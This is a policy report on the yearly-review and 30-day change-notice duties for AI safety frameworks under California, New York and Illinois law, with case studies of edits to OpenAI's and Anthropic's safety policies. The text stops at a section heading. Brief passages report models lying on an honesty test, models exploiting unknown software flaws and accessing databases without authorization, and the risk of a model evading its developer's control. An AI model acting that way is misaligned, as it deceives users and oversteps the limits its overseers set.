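# Annual review and change-notice rules for legally required AI safety frameworks

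## The safety frameworks that state laws now require

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a company that builds the most powerful AI models explains how it manages the risk of those models contributing to a catastrophe. Three American states now require the largest developers to publish one. California's governor signed the first of these laws in September 2025, New York's governor signed the second that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026. All three laws also require the developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any materially modified version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

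Companies wrote safety frameworks for their own use before any state attached legal duties to them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, contains a finding that the major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which gave the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) its present form, contains nearly the same finding.

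### What the document covers and who owes one

All three statutes define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The last two words are narrower than they sound. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve the model doing one of three things:

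- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time. It also excludes a collapse in a company's share price, because lost equity value does not count as property damage. A framework can therefore meet the legal requirements without covering privacy, bias or users' mental health.

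The duty to publish a framework applies to a "large frontier developer", which is a company that meets two tests. It must have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. It and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company can meet this test. A developer that meets only the computing test does not have to publish a framework, but it must still publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state.

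The state laws don't name the companies they cover, but McKay, in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind as examples of the laboratories California intended to cover. The companies covered could change, because from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

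The tests are the same in all three states, though some summaries suggest otherwise. The amended New York text has neither the threshold of 100 people nor the minimum of $100 million in computing costs that Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) attribute to it in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. New York limits its law to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly within the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges there. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's guide, notes that California's act has no express geographic limit and so may reach developers based elsewhere. This difference hardly matters for a company that sells a chatbot nationwide.

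### The developer writes the rules and must then follow them

Under SB 53 a large frontier developer must describe how it approaches ten matters:

1. building national and international standards, and industry best practice, into the framework;
2. setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
3. applying safeguards in light of those tests;
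4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. revisiting and updating the framework itself, including any criteria that trigger an update;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers, learned in training, that determine a model's output) from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
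9. governing itself internally so that all this actually happens;
10. managing the risks of its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight.

The law sets the topics a framework must cover and lets the developer decide what to say about them. For instance, a company must explain its danger thresholds, but it chooses them itself and needs no official's approval. The section begins by requiring the developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, so a company that violates its own framework also violates the law.

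There are serious arguments for this arrangement. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California is putting SB 53 into effect, describes a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in rules that do not work if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. Letting companies design their own risk practices uses expertise that is mostly inside those companies, while disclosure gives the government evidence to check. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

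Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, objects that no law yet sets how safe a model must be before its developer releases it. For now, SB 53 leaves that standard to the company. Moses also reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations by 16 November on tougher measures, including mandatory independent verification. Two days after that deadline, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

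The rules on changing a framework therefore matter. For example, a framework might commit a company to withhold any model that could walk a novice through making a pathogen until outside testers have tried to defeat its safeguards. If the company releases such a model without that testing, it violates its framework and the state can sue. But if the company first rewrites the passage to use outside testers only where it sees fit, the framework still covers outside testing and the same release complies with it. The company must publish the new text and a reason for the change, but none of the three statutes lets an official reject a change because it weakens the framework.

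### The two-part rule

Section 22757.12(b) of California's Business and Professions Code requires a large frontier developer to "review and, as appropriate, update its frontier AI framework ...". If the developer "makes a material modification" to the framework, it must "clearly and conspicuously publish" the modified framework "and a justification for that modification within 30 days". In this report, a "change notice" means the modified framework and its justification together. The statutes have no name for this.

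A developer must review its framework every year, even if nothing has happened, and the review may end without an update. The duty to publish arises whenever the developer materially modifies the framework, whether or not a review prompted the change. A developer that releases a substantially modified *model* has a separate duty to publish a transparency report about that model, with its own required contents and deadline.

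New York copied California's rule. Section 1421(2) of its General Business Law, as published in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), has the same two sentences, with "thirty" spelled out. Illinois copied the rule too but added three words. Section 10(b) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the Illinois Act), as the governor signed it, requires the developer to publish the modified framework and justification "on its website". California and New York mention the website only in their original requirement to publish a framework. The addition probably changes nothing, because it is hard to see how a developer could publish a modified framework conspicuously anywhere else.

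The laws differ more in timing than in wording. SB 53's requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review, so California is the only state where developers have had to follow the rule so far. The Illinois Act takes effect a year later, but its framework requirement begins only in 2028. Section 10(b) has no start date of its own, and a developer has nothing to review or modify under the Act until it is required to have a framework.

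| Law | Two-part rule | Framework duty begins | Who can sue | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Section 22757.12(b) | 1 January 2026 | California attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Section 1421(2) | 1 January 2027 | New York attorney general | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois Act | Section 10(b) | 1 January 2028 | Illinois attorney general | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

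These are maximum penalties, and in each state the amount depends on the severity of the violation. They apply to violations such as failing to publish a required document or failing to follow the framework. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest technology companies it is negligible. According to Morrison Foerster, New York's maximums were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the 2026 amendment cut both by 90%.

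New York also gives a role to a new office within its Department of Financial Services. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the companion to the Senate bill, lets that office write rules under the act and fine developers that fail to file a separate disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts. The attorney general remains responsible for suing over the framework itself. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit.

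More states may join them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts with the same core. Congress could also override these state laws, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

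### "Approaches" and "in detail"

The frameworks that California and New York require share the same ten topics and two-part rule, but the laws introduce the topics differently. California and Illinois require the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. Morrison Foerster's description of the California and New York frameworks as identical is therefore not entirely accurate.

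The difference may result from the bargaining in Albany. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that her opening proposal was almost a copy of SB 53 and that legislative leaders then won some changes to strengthen it.

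On its face, New York's wording is more demanding than California's. A company can meet California's requirement to describe its approach to outside testing with a sentence about valuing independent perspectives. New York's requirement to describe in detail how the company handles outside testing seems to call for some information about which models the testers see, when they see them, and what the company does with their findings. An attorney general who thinks a framework is too thin has a stronger case in New York than in California.

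The wording also affects the change notice. Developers must publish modifications to the framework, and a vague framework rarely needs modifying. A developer whose framework promises only "appropriate" tests for biological risk can drop half its tests without changing the text, so it has no modified framework to publish. If the framework listed the tests, the developer would have to amend it or break it. The more detail a state can require at the start, the more later changes the change-notice rule can cover. Developers will probably prefer to maintain one framework for all three states, so New York's wording could raise the level of detail in all of them from 2027. Developers could also decide that what they already publish is detailed enough.

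### Two open questions

The value of the publication duty depends first on which changes count as material. All three legislatures used the word, but none defined "material modification", so the developer judges first, and it may not be eager to draw attention to a change it has just made. A broad reading would require developers to publish most substantive changes within a month, while a narrow one would let them change a framework a great deal through small amendments, each too minor to report.

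The other question is whether the duty reduces silent edits, which are changes to a published safety policy that the developer does not announce or leaves out of its own list of changes. A legal deadline and a required justification should make silent edits rarer, but only if developers treat those edits as material and someone notices when they don't. Any answer has to start from how developers handled changes to their safety policies when no law required them to announce those changes.

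## Unannounced changes to voluntary safety policies

A silent edit is a change that a company either never announces or leaves off its own list of changes. Someone who follows only the company's announcements won't find out about it. An incomplete list is probably more misleading than no announcement, because it gives readers a reason not to compare the versions themselves. Silent edits include corrected typos, but the concerning ones change what the company has promised to do.

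In the spring of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each made a change to their safety policies that critics called "quiet". A comparison of the old and new texts supports that description only for OpenAI's change.

### What a silent edit is not

Companies sometimes weaken a policy openly. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped including persuasion, a model's power to change what people believe or do, among the dangers it tests for before a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the change in its change log. The next day, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported experts' reactions. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the decision a mistake, while a safety researcher who asked for anonymity thought OpenAI's terms of service could deal with the problem. Even if an announced weakening is a worse decision than a silent edit, outsiders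 have a chance to debate it.

A company can also announce a change too late for the notice to be much use. If it lowers a requirement a few days before releasing a model that would otherwise have to meet it, outsiders learn of the change but have no time to influence it. They can fairly complain about the short notice, but the company has not hidden anything.

A company can change how it interprets a safety policy without changing the text, and a change log would not record this. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes such a case from February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated its cybersecurity capability "High". Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating called for safeguards in case the model itself pursued harmful ends (misalignment). OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and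 that it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also act for long periods without human direction. The framework's text partly supports both readings. It describes one of the cyber risks as arising "in conjunction with" that kind of autonomy, but it attaches no such condition to the safeguards it lists as required.

Finally, a company can keep its policy unchanged but not follow it. According to Gallagher, xAI published a framework in August 2025 that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model made for coding, so this case also involves a generous reading of the policy.

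SB 53 penalizes departures from a framework but requires a change notice only for material changes to its text. A developer that reinterprets its framework without changing the text does not have to give notice, and a court would have to decide whether the developer had complied with the framework.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a plan for testing its models for catastrophic risks, in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025. The disputed provision concerns fine-tuning, further training that specializes a model for a particular task. A company that tests only its general-purpose model can underestimate the danger, because a model that is bad at designing a pathogen may become much better at it once someone fine-tunes it on virology.

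OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to running tests on base models and "also on fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place. The company would repeat the tests as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI promised more generally to approximate what an attacker could get out of a model, using its most capable settings, a variant that rarely refuses, and the best supporting software available. The document mentions fine-tuning only as an example of how OpenAI might adjust its tests to the access outsiders will have: "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". OpenAI doesn't release the weights of its leading models, so the new version effectively dropped the old promise for those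 models. It also dropped the rule about doubled computing power.

The first appendix to the new version is a change log with 12 entries, but it does not list the removal of OpenAI's general promise to test fine-tuned versions. The closest entry sounds like an improvement. In it, OpenAI describes providing "more detail on our capability elicitation approach", where elicitation means trying to draw out everything a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the blog post announcing the new version, has a shorter list of what OpenAI called targeted improvements, which also omits the change.

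Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the change within a day. Goldman and Kahn quote his post on X, in which he wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". They also quote him as saying he was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, which it was not strictly required to do. They report no reply from the company on the fine-tuning point. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the change log because it was incomplete.

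According to Goldman and Kahn, Adler complains that the framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models. Their summary is slightly too broad, because OpenAI still mentions such tests for models whose weights it will release. But Adler's main charge holds up, because OpenAI silently narrowed a specific promise by leaving the edit off its list of changes.

OpenAI introduced the log with the words "Key changes include", so it did not claim that the list was complete. But the omitted change was not minor, which weakens this defense, and the log did mention that OpenAI was giving less priority to safety drills. The new rule itself may be sensible. If nobody outside the company can fine-tune a model without OpenAI's safeguards, then testing a version fine-tuned that way measures a danger that outsiders can't easily create unless they steal the weights. This is an argument for the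 change, but it doesn't justify leaving the change out of the log, where OpenAI could have explained it.

Nothing in either text shows whether OpenAI left the change out on purpose. It does seem to have been a loose way of keeping a log, because at least two other changes are missing:

- **Audits.** In 2023 OpenAI wrote that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations, on a schedule that its internal Safety Advisory Group would set or when its leadership or board asked. Under the 2025 text, outsiders evaluate a model's capabilities only if OpenAI decides that the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".
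- **Changes to the framework itself.** In 2023 OpenAI required any team that proposed a change to submit a summary of the evidence for it and against it. The 2025 text keeps a review by the Safety Advisory Group but drops the requirement to submit evidence.

Before OpenAI changed its fine-tuning promise, Adler had argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks. He praised the commitment but found little public evidence that OpenAI was keeping it. If he was right, OpenAI was already falling short of its policy, and the edit lowered the policy to match what the company was doing. A reader who saw only the 2025 version would not know there had been a gap.

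### Anthropic's security standard, May 2025

Anthropic's policy bases a model's protections on what the model can do. Anthropic must apply its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards when it can't rule out that a model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One of these standards, the ASL-3 Security Standard, is meant to stop attackers from stealing the model's weights. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without any of Anthropic's safeguards.

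Anthropic changed this standard on 14 May 2025, six weeks after its previous revision. The main text lists the same attackers in both versions, from hacktivists and organized criminals to the company's own employees. The edit was in footnote 11, attached to the word "employees".

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 31 March, promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert engineer controlled by a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". A new footnote counts insiders as basic only if they have no access to the systems that process model weights. Outsiders don't know how many employees have such access, but it could be a large share of the technical staff at a company whose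 main business is training and running models.

Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 protections. The next day, critics publicly complained that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. They suspected that when Anthropic decided the model needed ASL-3, its security met the new standard but not the old one. If so, it would have been violating its own policy. Nobody outside the company could check whether this was true or whether there was a more innocent explanation, such as Anthropic having met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up.

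Anthropic explained the change by arguing that theft adds little to the risk of amateurs making weapons with a model's help, and that the dangers of a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job don't depend on theft. The critics answered that a stolen model could spread widely, and that a less careful developer could use one to speed up its own AI research. The critics seem to have the stronger argument on the second risk, since a model that can do research is valuable to the sort of competitor that might steal it. The arguments about amateur weapons are more evenly balanced, because an amateur is unlikely to be the one who steals the model.

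Anthropic disclosed the change in a public update log under 14 May, the day it took effect. In the entry, Anthropic wrote that the policy now excludes both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones, and quoted the narrower exclusion from the old text. The log also links to a redline, a copy of the policy with the changes marked. Both were online when the critics raised the matter.

The entry was also on time under Anthropic's own rule, which was to update the public policy before any change took effect. The company had never promised longer notice. The case is best described as an announced weakening of the policy just before a release that appears to have required it.

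Anthropic's description of the edit as "a minor revision" is harder to defend. The edit changed only a footnote, but it meant the standard no longer covered many of the employees best placed to steal a model. Readers who see the word "minor" are less likely to open the redline, so the announcement did some of the same damage as a silent edit.

### What companies promised about changing their policies

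Anthropic had promised to tell the public about changes to its safety policy, and it did. OpenAI had made no such promise. Its 2023 framework required it to document decisions for its board and staff.

OpenAI's silence on this point was normal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and quoted what each company had written about updates. Four of them (Cohere, Meta, Naver and NVIDIA) wrote little more than that they would update their policies as the technology developed. The other eight were more specific:

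| Company | Who approves or reviews a change | How often it reviews the policy | What it promises to tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Board of directors, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No fixed interval | New text before it takes effect, and a change log |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides | At least once a year | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind | Corporate governance bodies | At least once a year | Nothing |
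| Magic | Board of directors, with outside advice (for changes to its thresholds and tests) | No fixed interval | Nothing |
| G42 | Executive Leadership Committee | Once a year by outsiders, more often internally | Nothing |
| Microsoft | Chief Responsible AI Officer | Every six months | Updates on adoption, "where appropriate" |
| Amazon | Not specified | At least once a year | Nothing |
| xAI | Not specified | No fixed interval | It "intends" to publish updates |

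The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that helps to choose Anthropic's board.

Six companies named a person or body that would approve or review changes to their safety policies, but only three made any promise about publishing those changes. Of those three, Microsoft and xAI worded their promises in ways that allowed them not to publish. Only Anthropic promised a change log.

Internal approval has some value, because a product team can't rewrite Anthropic's policy without the board's approval. But the people who approve a change work for the company or sit on its board, and they may want the change as much as the product team does. Outsiders can object to a change only if they know about it. Under most of these policies, a company could have made a substantial change without announcing it and without violating its commitments.

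### Whether companies should be free to edit

Companies have good reasons to want room to change these policies. They wrote them before anyone knew much about the risks, and OpenAI described its own 2023 risk thresholds as speculative. Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months, but it finished one round three days late because its staff wanted to do the tests properly. In October 2024 it disclosed the delay and lengthened the interval to six months, saying the shorter one encouraged rushed work. Staff may also learn something new just before a release, when they are studying the model most closely, so a late change is not proof of bad faith.

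Strict promises can also bias the tests that are supposed to trigger them. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, as writing that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If a test result would force a company to stop work while its competitors carried on, its staff have a strong motive to find that the model isn't dangerous. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, but he gave the pressure as a reason why the company rewrote the policy in February 2026.

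Criticism of companies that withdraw safety promises might also lead other companies to conclude that vague policies are the safest to publish. By Adler's account, OpenAI was the only developer that had promised task-specific testing, so it was the only one that critics could catch withdrawing the promise. Its competitors had promised less and attracted no headlines for it.

These arguments for letting companies change their policies are mostly right, but they don't justify leaving a change off the list of changes. Listing a change takes a few sentences and leaves the company just as free to make it. OpenAI could have written that it would now test fine-tuned versions only where outsiders could make them, and some of its critics might have agreed with the change.

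Last-minute changes are harder to address, because a company can fully announce one without leaving anyone time to respond. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks less priority just as AI systems were approaching them. A short public comment period before any weakening takes effect would help, with an exception for emergencies. It would have given critics of Anthropic's footnote a chance to make their case before the release of Claude Opus 4.

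Companies that have to announce every retreat from a safety policy may well promise less, or promise it more vaguely, and this is a serious concern. But specific promises also lose value if a company can withdraw them without telling anyone, because outsiders can then treat them only as a description of the company's plans on the day it published the document.

Voluntary disclosure also puts companies that do it well at a disadvantage. Anthropic's log made its edit easy to find, and critics used the log against the company within nine days. Readers can find the omissions in OpenAI's log only by comparing two long documents line by line. A company that keeps a complete log can therefore expect more criticism than one that makes the same changes and records fewer of them. A legal disclosure duty for every large developer could remove this disadvantage if it covers edits like these.

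## The duty to review a framework at least once a year

SB 53 requires a yearly review but requires an update only "as appropriate", according to Public.Law's text of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The developer makes the initial judgment about whether an update is appropriate.

Summaries of the law often blur the distinction between reviewing a framework and updating it. Mayer Brown (2025) writes that developers must "review and update" the framework every year, and ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) says they must "annually update" it. The National Law Review describes a duty to update the framework within 30 days of any material change, but the statute's 30-day deadline is for publishing a framework that the developer has already modified. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, understates the duty by treating the annual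 review as merely implied. A company that follows the stricter summaries will do more than the law requires, which is harmless. An outsider who relies on them may think a developer has broken the law because its framework has not changed in a year, but that alone is not a violation.

A developer that reviews its framework and decides that no changes are needed has complied with the annual review duty. It owes no change notice because it has modified nothing, and section 22757.12 does not require it to announce the review, keep a record of it or send the findings to the state. Outsiders therefore cannot distinguish this developer from one that never reviewed its framework.

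The words "as appropriate" limit this somewhat. If a framework relied on a test that every recent model passes easily, an attorney general could argue that the developer should have replaced the test. But that argument would be much easier to make with a record of what the reviewers considered. Careful companies will probably keep one anyway. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Vivek Mohan of the law firm Gibson Dunn advises developers to maintain an "objectively reasonable narrative" they can show regulators and the public.

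### When the first reviews fall due

SB 53 does not define "year" for this purpose or set a starting date for the count. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announced Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the law took effect, so the first year could be counted from either date. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that no other major developer had yet detailed its plans. The annual review duty covers this framework but not Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because the company kept that as a separate, voluntary safety policy.

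Anthropic has to complete a review by 19 December 2026 if the year runs from publication, or by 31 December if it runs from the day the law took effect or if "year" means a calendar year. The later date seems right, because Anthropic had no legal duty to review anything until 1 January 2026. Either way, the first California reviews are due by the end of 2026, except for companies that became large frontier developers later. A company that has already reviewed its framework this year has met the deadline.

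The duty to review a framework at least once a year could mean every twelve months or once in each calendar year. A developer that reviewed its framework in January 2026 would have to review it again by January 2027 under the first reading, but could wait until December 2027 under the second. The twelve-month reading fits the text better, because the legislature wrote "calendar year" in the revenue test for large frontier developers and could have done the same here. It also fits the purpose of the rule, since most people would not call reviews 23 months apart annual. Still, a developer could adopt the calendar-year reading in good faith.

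OpenAI (2026) published its own compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May. Section 7.2 commits the company to an assessment "at least once every 12 months from the Effective Dates" of SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, which has its own twelve-month assessment. The first deadline therefore falls only seven months after publication. Later assessments can be more than twelve months apart, because twelve-month periods that start on 1 January are calendar years. OpenAI could assess the framework early in one year and late in the next and still keep to its wording.

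New York and Illinois have the same review clause, so the same uncertainty will arise there. The first reviews should be due by the end of 2027 in New York and by the end of 2028 in Illinois.

It is also unclear how thorough a review has to be. A company that rewrites its whole framework has presumably reviewed it, but amending one footnote, as Anthropic did in its voluntary policy in May 2025, shows only that the company reviewed that footnote. Because the duty is to review the framework, a narrow amendment shouldn't restart the one-year period, although nothing in the statute rules that out.

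### The triggers that developers write for themselves

SB 53 requires a review at least once a year and lets the developer decide whether to review more often. Under section 22757.12(a)(6), the framework must describe how the developer approaches "revisiting and updating" it, "including any criteria that trigger updates". This requirement is weak because the word "any" allows for having no criteria, so a developer without them can probably comply by explaining that it reviews the framework once a year. If the framework does include a trigger, the developer must follow it, because it has to comply with its own framework.

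The same paragraph requires the developer to explain how it decides that a *model* has changed enough to need a new transparency report. This is separate from changing the framework. Cybersecurity Law Report confuses the two when it summarizes New York's version as covering when changes to a model require an update of the framework.

The firmest triggers for an update appeared in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December 2025. xAI wrote that it would update the document "as circumstances change, before major new capabilities are launched, and in response to incidents". "As circumstances change" is vague, and xAI did not define a major new capability. But launches and some incidents are public, so anyone could compare their dates with the date on the framework and ask xAI about a missing update.

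Six months later xAI replaced the document with its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective 30 June. xAI promises only to review the new framework "periodically" and expects significant changes as its models improve. The framework lists trigger points, including the release of an updated model and a serious incident, at which xAI "may" run small-scale tests of a model. xAI also commits to a full risk assessment of its models and a review of its security goal at least once a year. It makes no such commitment to review the framework itself, though the statute requires it to.

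OpenAI lists more triggers than xAI but keeps more control over them. Besides the twelve-month assessment, it names several developments that could prompt one:

- changes in law or regulatory guidance;
- changes in the capabilities of frontier models;
- new safeguards;
- incidents elsewhere in the industry;
- new best practices and standards.

These factors are sensible and cover most reasons for a framework to go out of date. But they are "factors considered by OpenAI's legal function", so the company's lawyers decide when one has become important enough to act on. An outsider could point to a jump in capabilities and still be unable to show that OpenAI had missed a deadline. OpenAI is more specific about procedure. It names the officers who may propose an update, puts the legal department in charge of the process, and says that an assessment will consider whether the framework is adequate.

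Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* nearly repeats the statute in stating that Meta will review the document "at least annually" and update it "as appropriate". Google DeepMind writes in the overview of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that it will review the framework periodically and expects it to "evolve substantially".

Developers could describe their framework assessments more precisely. METR's *Safety Security Framework Diff* (2025), an example framework, has separate headings for what triggers an assessment of the framework and what the assessment contains. SB 53 mentions the triggers but not the contents. New York's "in detail" wording may lead developers to say more about both, but Michael Atleson of the law firm DLA Piper told Cybersecurity Law Report that those two words may make no difference.

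### How the review clause reached its present form

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had already included a review duty in SB 1047, a much stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the bill as it stood that June would have required a developer to review its "safety and security protocol" every year and modify it "as necessary". That wording is close to SB 53's "as appropriate", though the surrounding duties were very different.

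The June 2024 draft required the protocol to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Someone reviewing the protocol therefore had to judge whether it still gave that assurance as models became more capable. SB 53 gives reviewers no equivalent test, because it only requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to ten topics, and a framework can meet that requirement even after the approach has stopped working.

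The draft would also have helped the state find out whether developers had done their reviews. Developers would have certified their compliance to a new state office every year, so one that had skipped its review would have had to admit it or certify falsely. They would also have sent the office a copy of the protocol within 10 business days of any modification, material or not. Outside auditors would have checked compliance starting in 2028.

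Wiener's next bill did not at first require a yearly review. *SB 53* (2025), a committee analysis for a hearing that July, lists a duty to publish and justify material modifications within 30 days, but no duty to review a protocol the developer has not changed. The committee's amendments would have added yearly outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers were following their protocols. An outline of the August text in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) still includes a section on audits, and its heading for subdivision (b) mentions only modifications.

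By 5 September, the bill included the yearly review and the paragraph on revisiting and updating, but no longer included the audits. The committee's second analysis of SB 53 (2025) attributes their removal to "opposition concerns".

| Draft | Yearly review by the developer | Duty after a change | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Yes, with modifications "as necessary" | Send a copy to the state within 10 business days of any modification | From 2028 |
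| SB 53, July 2025 | Not listed | Publish and justify material modifications within 30 days | From 2030, under the committee's amendments |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Yes, with updates "as appropriate" | Publish and justify material modifications within 30 days | None |

SB 53 lost an outside audit and gained a review by the developer itself, a trade that may or may not have been intended. An auditor would have checked whether the developer was following its protocol, while a reviewer checks whether the protocol is still adequate. A law could reasonably require both, and an auditor could also have confirmed that the review took place.

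New York's law moved in a similar direction after Hochul signed it in December 2025. According to Cybersecurity Law Report, the signed version required developers to have safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm before they deployed a model. Atleson calls such duties "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks. Anyone rereading a New York protocol under those duties would have considered whether the safeguards were still good enough, much as under SB 1047. The March 2026 amendments replaced those duties with California's framework and review clause.

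### Whether a year is too long

One objection to a yearly review is that AI changes too quickly. According to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's report on putting SB 53 into effect, models were documented exploiting previously unknown software flaws and accessing external databases without authorization in the year after the law passed. These dangers had previously been hypothetical. If a company wrote its framework before those events and reviewed it twelve months later, the framework could be badly out of date for most of that year.

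The two xAI frameworks show how quickly a framework can go out of date. In December 2025, xAI reported that its models were still below a human professional at offensive hacking, and it relied on training them to refuse criminal requests. By June 2026, it wrote that frontier models could already meaningfully help attackers develop exploits and run campaigns, and it had added filters and monitoring to the safeguards it described. A yearly schedule would have allowed xAI to keep the December version for another six months.

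The best reply to the objection is that xAI did not wait. Leading companies have often revised their frameworks sooner than the law requires. According to the blog post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google DeepMind published versions in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, never more than nine months apart. Developers must also publish a transparency report with every new model, including a summary of its risk assessments, so the public gets new information even when the framework stays the same.

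This reply is only partly convincing. The companies are in the habit of revising their frameworks quickly, but they could stop. OpenAI left its first Preparedness Framework in place for 16 months. Some of the recent revisions may also owe more to new laws than to new risks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five developers had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the documents had "weak teeth". Developers may have less reason to hurry once the deadlines have passed. A transparency report also summarizes the tests that a developer's framework provides for, so it may not help with a danger that the framework leaves out.

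The companies' own review triggers don't reliably fill the gap either. xAI's first framework had the triggers that would be easiest to enforce, but they lasted six months. OpenAI's depend on its lawyers' judgment. Companies also have a reason to avoid firm triggers, because each one creates a deadline they can miss, while SB 53 imposes no penalty for writing "periodically" instead.

Shortening the interval would probably not help much. Anthropic found in 2024 that testing its models every three months encouraged rushed work, and a quarterly framework review could easily become a formality. Tying the review to events would make more sense. A developer would have to review its framework before releasing a model that crosses one of its own danger thresholds, and after any critical safety incident. It could then add a dated line to the framework recording the review and whether anything changed.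 That would take a few minutes and let outsiders see whether the developer had reviewed an unchanged framework.

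## What counts as a material modification

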